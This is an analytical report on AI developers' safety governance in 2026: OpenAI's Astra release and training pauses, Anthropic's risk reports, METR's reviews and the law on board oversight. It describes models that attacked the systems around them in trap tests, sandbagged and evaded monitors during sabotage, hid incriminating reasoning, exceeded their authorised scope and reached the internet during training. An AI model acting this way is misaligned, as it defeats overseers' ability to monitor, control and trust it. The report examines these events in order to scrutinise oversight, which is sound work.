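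Further tests, which OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

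OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical designation. A limited number of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for people defending computer systems.

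To justify the release, OpenAI had to show that it could handle both people misusing Astra and Astra misbehaving on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. To test for misbehaviour, staff modelled scenarios on the July breach, giving an agent a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests. By the rule of three, even 100 tests without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

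OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

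Reduced monitorability makes some of the favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have contained less for a monitor to find. The traps are better evidence because an attempt to break into a server is visible in a model's actions, even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

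A model that can hide its abilities also weakens the first step of the release procedure. This hardly matters for cybersecurity, where Astra is already at the top level, but it could matter for biology or AI research. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to work around deliberate underperformance when testing or assuming a conservatively high score. OpenAI doesn't state in the overview whether staff did either.

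Under the framework, Sam Altman or someone he designated was to decide whether to release Astra. In its two September announcements, OpenAI did not say who made the decision, what the SAG recommended or what government testers found, and it did not describe any review by the SSC. Outsiders can therefore read the case for releasing the model, but they can't tell whether anyone inside the company argued against it.

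The decision meant that OpenAI partly suspended work for nearly four weeks and needed computing power to monitor every use of the released model with tools. It has not given a monetary cost for either. The safeguards may also slow or stop customers' legitimate work by wrongly flagging it as misuse, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

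OpenAI kept updating Astra's system card after the launch. According to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026), it added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An always-on agent has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that waits for questions, so this kind of change could call for new reports under the framework, but the log entry does not mention a new review.

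### Whether OpenAI had rules for a Critical model

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. It had not yet specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

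Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI published the update. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, credits the company with pausing some work on Astra, as intended under the framework. But the coalition argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards instead of using a standard written in advance, and that it began revising the framework only after a serious incident.

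OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI described new requirements for isolation, network controls and monitoring, and promised to add them to its framework. Two weeks later, it concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the framework's existing text.

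Whether OpenAI broke its own rule on halting development depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI did not need to halt, because it had by then specified safeguards that it considered adequate. If it applied from 7 August, when OpenAI began treating Astra as possibly Critical, the company did not fully comply, because it slowed development but continued some Astra training under stricter controls. OpenAI can defend continuing, because the framework calls only for additional safeguards when staff forecast that a model will reach Critical.

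The coalition's stronger point is that a company writing a standard while it waits to restart a training run has a reason to require only the safeguards its engineers have managed to build. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this. A standard written in 2025 would also have been cruder, because nobody had yet tested a model like Astra, but it would have given the SAG something fixed to measure the safeguards against.

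OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework since then, and in late September it was still working on its separate framework for safety cases. By 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, OpenAI suggested criteria centred on whether people can still monitor the model. Three months earlier, it had released Astra while reporting that the model had become harder to monitor.

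The proposal would also need a reliable way to tell when a model is approaching the limit. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

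### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing the previous version, Astra. It had planned to release the new model to the public in October 2026, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relays this account from the Wall Street Journal.

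OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within scope, among other things, and the Preparedness Framework helps explain why a failure to do so could stop a launch. OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own because it can't act autonomously, has good values, follows instructions, can't escape oversight or lacks the access it would need. Astra's hacking skills make it hard to argue that the model can't act autonomously, and its ability to evade monitors weakens the claim that it can't escape oversight. Limited access is also hard to argue because customers want agents that can use their files and accounts. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the model having good values and following instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was similar in these respects, poor results on staying within scope would have undermined much of that case. This is a reconstruction, since OpenAI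 has not published its reasoning in that detail.

The public record doesn't show who made the decision, how often the model exceeded its scope, how serious the worst case was or how much the delay cost. The SSC may have been involved in the decision, since its chair testified in May that it had formally requested delays to two earlier releases, according to Not For Private Gain.

A company that cancels a public release may still let its own staff use the model. An agent too unreliable for customers could be writing code inside OpenAI, where it might have access to far more sensitive systems. According to its safety overview, OpenAI requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI has not made public whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed or what staff may now use it for.

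The decision still looks like an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI gave more weight to a trial's popularity with users than to testers' doubts. But the later decision was easier, because a log of an agent exceeding its permissions is easier to act on than a feeling that a chatbot's tone is off, and because OpenAI was under far more scrutiny by September 2026.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

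Holding back a release leaves the training of later models untouched. In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI also paused training itself.

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training that it had already taken, along with a longer hold on its largest planned run. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company "would pause" some training, as if the two-week pause were still to come.

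| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause in late September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach and signs that Astra might be Critical | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run stopped for longer | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models |
| Restart condition | Stronger isolation, network controls, monitoring and evidence of alignment | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards in place |
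| Outcome | Largest run restarted on 28 August; some small experimental runs still on hold on 1 September | Pause lasted 11 days |

In November OpenAI gave the 11-day figure and attributed the September pause to the DNS breach of 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) had linked the pause to the earlier government-site incidents. Both the breach and those incidents could have influenced the decision, because OpenAI disclosed the incidents only hours before announcing the pause. The Associated Press also reported the restart condition, which depends on whether OpenAI's leaders are confident. This condition is much vaguer than August's because nobody outside the company can check whether it has been met.

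The August conditions were more concrete. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not resume their work until the conditions were met, however long that took. Tying a restart to finished repairs is safer than setting a date, because the date can arrive before the engineers have fixed anything.

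But the conditions did not prevent another escape. In August OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromise would let a model reach the internet without authorisation. The September breach came 23 days after the largest run restarted, and according to the public account, a single misconfiguration was enough to cause it. OpenAI has not said whether the model came from that run. The company can fairly say that its monitoring worked, since staff were reviewing the alert within 20 minutes. But whoever approved the August restart seems to have accepted a control that did not work as designed. A safer rule would require testers who did not build the control to try to bypass it before training resumes.

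Training has probably resumed at scale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is due to assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved either restart, or what happened to the small experimental runs that were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August but gave no figures. In a later proposal for shared limits, it said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This is a real problem, because a developer that pauses alone takes on all the losses from the delay, even though everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster. Altman said in August that OpenAI would act unilaterally until the industry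 agreed on standards.

OpenAI has an interest in presenting its pauses as sacrifices. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Both could be true, since a company can neglect warnings for months and then sacrifice a lot to repair the damage. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. If so, the delay is a better example of caution than OpenAI's two pauses, which both followed a breach.

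### Whether the Frontier Governance Framework is weaker

The coalition Not For Private Gain also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and identifies four differences between them.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the top level of danger | Halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No explicit halt; development may continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
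| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it when a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant agents, and any model at the Critical level | Covers some models, for the risk that they evade oversight |

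The coalition is right about these differences, although the gap on outside testing is narrow because OpenAI keeps wide discretion under both documents. The newer framework is also broader in some respects. It has a lower threshold for harm, and under it OpenAI assesses manipulation and loss of control, though it describes most of that work as exploratory. The Preparedness Framework no longer includes persuasion as a tracked risk.

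The differences matter because the two documents don't have the same legal force. California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the newer framework, but most of the stricter promises appear only in the older one. Future managers could therefore drop the halt rule without obviously breaking the commitments OpenAI made under California's law.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition directly. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. Separating the two frameworks this way is reasonable, because a company would probably make fewer voluntary promises if regulators could punish it for breaking any of them. But the public then has to trust OpenAI to keep the halt rule, which the company has a lot of room to interpret, as the events of August 2026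 showed.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The people who assess models under these documents may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and split its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate leads for biological risk and cybersecurity. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day, quoting a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

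The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article. Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The OECD's summary is therefore too definite in treating the disbanding as established.

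Both sides accept that OpenAI assigned the work to separate leaders. They disagree about whether those leaders still form a team, but it matters more whether somebody considers the risks together. Constantin wrote that no single team now does. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does, but one executive with many other duties may not have time to notice when a result in cybersecurity changes how a result in AI research should be interpreted. If the report is right, OpenAI also reorganized its risk assessors about a week before it announced that Astra, their hardest case, might be Critical.

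## Reviewing risk on a schedule

Some of the most capable models never reach a release review. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos, and that it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, and had released none of them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company that reviewed risk only before launches would have examined none of the three, even while its staff used its best internal model for research.

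Risk can also rise while the model stays the same, because a company can run more copies of it or give it wider permissions. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. Doubling the number of agents would roughly double the number of blocked actions, and probably increase the number the monitor missed, without a launch to prompt a review.

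Sometimes a company revises a risk estimate because it has learned something new. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Axios, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

### Published intervals

Developers and governments have set several intervals for looking at risk again, whether or not a launch is coming.

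| Review | Who sets it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on Anthropic's models | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every three to six months |
| Review of the developer's safety framework | California's SB 53 | At least once a year |
| Summary, for the state's Office of Emergency Services, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's SB 53 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing |
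| Assessment of whether the safety framework is adequate and the developer is following it | EU Code of Practice | At least every 12 months |
| Updated report on a developer's most capable models on the market | EU Code of Practice | At least every six months, with exceptions |

The annual reviews mostly cover a company's rules, so a developer could carry one out faithfully and learn nothing about a model it trained last month. California's three-month summary is the only legal requirement in the table specifically for internal use, and the developer can propose a different schedule. The EU's six-month update covers models on the market, so it would not apply to Model 2. Developers can also skip the update if the model has not changed, or if they will launch a more capable one within a month. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

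Anthropic set its reporting interval itself. It could keep this commitment by reporting every three months or every six, although reporting every six months would leave leaders with much older information.

No frontier developer appears to publish how often its executives meet to discuss safety or what they review. Anthropic comes closest, having formally required regular briefings for the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026, but its summary of the change doesn't specify how often. Outsiders can see when a company publishes a report, but not whether its executives discuss risk every week or only when the next report is due.

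### What an interval costs

A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months. The second column below uses that rate. The third shows how close to a threshold a model can be at one review and still be below it at the next.

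| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Highest safe level at a review, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 84% |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 59% |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| One year | 8 times | 13% |

A company that reviews its models monthly can wait until a model is fairly close to the threshold before adding safeguards. If it reviews them every six months, it has to add safeguards when a model is about a third of the way there, which will look premature to anyone who wants to ship it. If executives choose the longer interval but act only at 90% of the threshold, they accept a good chance that a model will cross it between reviews.

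These figures are based on the assumptions that the capability grows at a constant rate and that task length is a fair measure of danger. The second assumption is weak because a model that can do 16 hours of work instead of eight might gain no dangerous ability, or it might gain the one step it had been missing for a dangerous task.

Growth is also less smooth than the formula implies, because capabilities jump when a new model arrives. A review held the day before staff get access to that model is out of date the next day. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety argument, the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

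The rate of capability growth may also change. If capabilities began doubling every two months, they would grow 2.8-fold between quarterly reviews and eightfold between half-yearly ones.

Preparing a report adds to the delay. Anthropic's August report assessed the models it had on 15 July and came out on 14 August. If the next report came out six months later, the information in the August report would by then be seven months old. At the four-month doubling rate, capabilities would have grown 3.4 times in that period.

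More frequent reports would shorten this delay, but the August report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Writing a report that long every month would take safety staff away from other work. A two-page monthly update on what has changed since the last full report would give executives most of the benefit.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

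Much of the report concerns misalignment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. If it has missed such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its conclusion that risk is low therefore depends more on the models being well behaved than on its ability to contain a misaligned one.

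Anthropic had also rewritten two capability thresholds since its previous report. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the narrower wording, but unless Anthropic also applies the old definition, a reader who sees no crossing in either report can't tell how much of that is due to the models and how much to the change in definition.

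The second rewritten threshold covers automated AI research. It is meant to warn of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Such a loop may leave a company much less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. The warning has to come well before AI can do the research alone, so the threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration". In the August report, Anthropic in effect assessed this by asking whether AI had made its research twice as fast.

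Under the version of Anthropic's policy that GovAI analysed, crossing the threshold would require the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It would not require the company to stop training. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments.

Anthropic had to use indirect evidence to estimate how much AI had sped up its research, because its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into the company's products, but faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. In the public report, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

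Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sentence would have led many people to interpret the public report differently.

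METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but objected to how Anthropic presented the speed-up. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

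METR's argument is the stronger one. Suppose the best estimate is 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above two is then about 37%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance but leave it well above zero. An executive who reads "not yet" is likely to put the matter off until the next report, while one who reads "about a one-in-three chance that we have already crossed the threshold" is more likely to ask what the company would do differently if it had.

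The dispute also shows how a series of reports lets readers follow a concern over time. METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it, and by August this had become the main question.

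METR's reviews also took time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's review of the research section followed on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, and capabilities would have grown by a factor of 1.9 if they doubled every four months.

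### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

On the same day in November, METR published a second study, of Anthropic's progress up to October. Its researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

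The estimates vary widely with the method.

| Measure | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team | Rests partly on evidence the public can't see |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 | The range ignores uncertainty about which models to include |
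| The same index with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these versions fit the data about equally well |
| The analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Says less about Anthropic in particular |
| Anthropic's own figure when it released Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Informal polls in which staff voted with emoji |

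The figure of 1.4 comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the comparison with Haiku 5.5 comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Together, the benchmark results are good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence of how much.

METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later increase look bigger. If the earlier pace was 20% below normal, for example, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times would bring it to only about 1.5 times the normal pace. Well-specified tasks may also overstate the gain, because developers find it easiest to train models on them. The estimate might instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

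Employees' answers need not conflict with METR's estimate. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. People could therefore feel 12 times as productive in a company that is moving only twice as fast as before. This calculation doesn't strengthen the polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

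METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest. In METR's subjective judgement, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI was speeding up its research, while METR's figure of two covers speedup from every cause. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 1.8 times, slightly below Anthropic's factor of two. Neither number is precise enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read both the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed it already, according to a quote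 in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A single jump when Mythos arrived could explain the data from public models alone. Including the newer, unreleased internal models made a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible, according to Brinsa. Executives who follow progress through launches would miss the same evidence as the public, even though their own staff have the scores.

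METR found that people still do the research, mostly with AI as an assistant, but employees described early signs of AI working more independently. METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would become a bottleneck within 12 months. It was not very confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If METR is right, a review interval that was adequate in 2025 could soon be too long.

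### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In that post he defended the redactions but did not answer METR's complaint that the August report had understated the acceleration.

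ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish also promised a further report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks". It would cover how fast the company was progressing, where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and what new steps it was taking on safety and security. Anthropic does not appear to have published this report yet. Its next regular risk report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027, so the two may be the same document.

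His answer on the policy will matter most, because he is the person at Anthropic who interprets it. If he concludes the company has not crossed the threshold, he will need to explain whether he is counting all of the speed-up or only the part due to AI, and which date he is using. The date matters because a figure just below two in July could well have passed two by October.

### Reviews triggered by a measured change

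A company can also review its models whenever an important figure changes by a set amount. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index could provide such a figure. It grades the company's AI research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

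If Anthropic had called a review each time that share doubled from 1%, it would have held four in six months, at 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. A schedule of one report every three to six months would have required only one or two. The extra reviews would also have come when the work was changing fastest. Staff would still have had to measure the share every few weeks, since a trigger can't work on a figure calculated only twice a year.

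Triggers can also go off by chance. In the earlier examples, the imaginary developer's unreleased model solved seven of ten cyber tasks, and the warning level was eight. If the model's true success rate is 70%, it will score eight or more about 38% of the time without having improved. With the 40 extra tasks that the testers asked for and a warning level of 40 out of 50, this would happen about 8% of the time, so executives would have fewer unnecessary meetings.

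A trigger that never goes off is a more dangerous failure, because nobody notices it. For instance, a trigger tied to one of the tests that had become too easy for Anthropic's models by August would not go off however much the models improved. Managers may also be tempted to raise a warning level as a model approaches it. A scheduled review avoids both problems because it happens whatever the figures show, and it gives outside reviewers time to prepare.

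The EU Code combines the two methods. Besides making six-month updates, developers must revise a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example by new tools or a serious incident. This covers changes that would not show up in any figure, but it relies on a company recognising that its own argument has weakened, and the people best placed to notice may be those who wrote the argument.

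The imaginary developer could hold a full review every three months and send executives a short update every month. It would hold the next full review early if staff were about to get a more capable internal model, the share of research led by AI doubled, an agent caused a Level 4 incident, or a model solved nearly every task in a dangerous-capability test.

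## What a board needs to know and what it can do

Executives can call an early review whenever a figure worries them. Directors usually meet only a few times a year, and most of what they know comes from the executives they supervise. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, does not let directors simply wait to hear about problems.

### The legal duty to oversee

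The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings them important information in time. Delaware's Supreme Court later held that directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

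In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the Delaware Supreme Court treated food safety as "mission critical". The board had no committee responsible for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The court let the case proceed because neither the regulatory compliance nor the briefings gave the board a way to learn about food safety in particular.

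The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety, did not ask for regular safety reports and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let them pursue claims over both the missing reporting system and the response to the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

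In a January 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The company's head of human resources had to watch for signs of harassment and report them to his superiors. By the same logic, an AI developer's chief executive would have to watch for danger across the whole company, and its head of safety across its models. An on-call responder is probably not an officer, so the duty would begin with the first executive who heard the warning. Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had acted on the complaints they knew about.

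Allen himself called this possibly the hardest theory in company law to win on. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf and normally must first show that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The shareholder needs detailed facts to show this, before anyone can question a witness. The shareholder must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Poor judgement or a clumsy reporting system isn't enough.

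In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, in a case similar to ones an AI developer might face. Hackers had used the company's software to get into customers' systems, and shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The judge thought the oversight was poor but saw no bad faith, because the board had made committees responsible for cybersecurity and the shareholders had not shown that the company knowingly broke a law. Courts are more willing to blame directors for lawbreaking than for a business risk that turns out badly. California's SB 53 may therefore matter to directors beyond its penalties, because a developer that ignores its own published framework now risks breaking a statute.

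No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the safety of a frontier model. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But an oversight claim belongs to the company, so campaigners can't normally bring one unless they own shares. The nearest precedent at an AI developer concerns privacy. Meta's shareholders took an oversight claim about Facebook users' data to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day.

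Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, anyone can buy a share and with it the right to sue, though generally only over events after the purchase. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. An ordinary oversight claim requires no minimum shareholding, but shareholders who sue a listed PBC for getting that balance wrong must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.

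The law gives lawyers a reason to keep bad news out of board papers. Since a 2025 change to Delaware law, shareholders who inspect a company's records before suing mostly get formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A director who received a clear written warning and did nothing is easier to sue than one who never saw it. But under *Marchand*, minutes that never mention a company's central risk can be evidence against its board.

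### What OpenAI's board did not know in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return, and he was chief executive again five days later, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

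In May 2024, Toner explained the vote on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one such case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and one OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee in a corridor after a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board.

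OpenAI rejected Toner's version. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute, said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting it. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dispute for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

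These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety checks without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI could fairly argue that ChatGPT was a research preview built on technology already available to customers, so staff had little reason to think the board would want notice. But the board seems never to have decided which events it had to be told about in advance. If it had listed them in writing, directors could have pointed to a broken rule instead of arguing over how candid Altman had been.

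The OpenAI board's power to dismiss Sam Altman was weaker than it looked, because investors and staff could make the company unworkable without him. An order to delay one release would have met far less resistance. In 2024, the year after the dismissal, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

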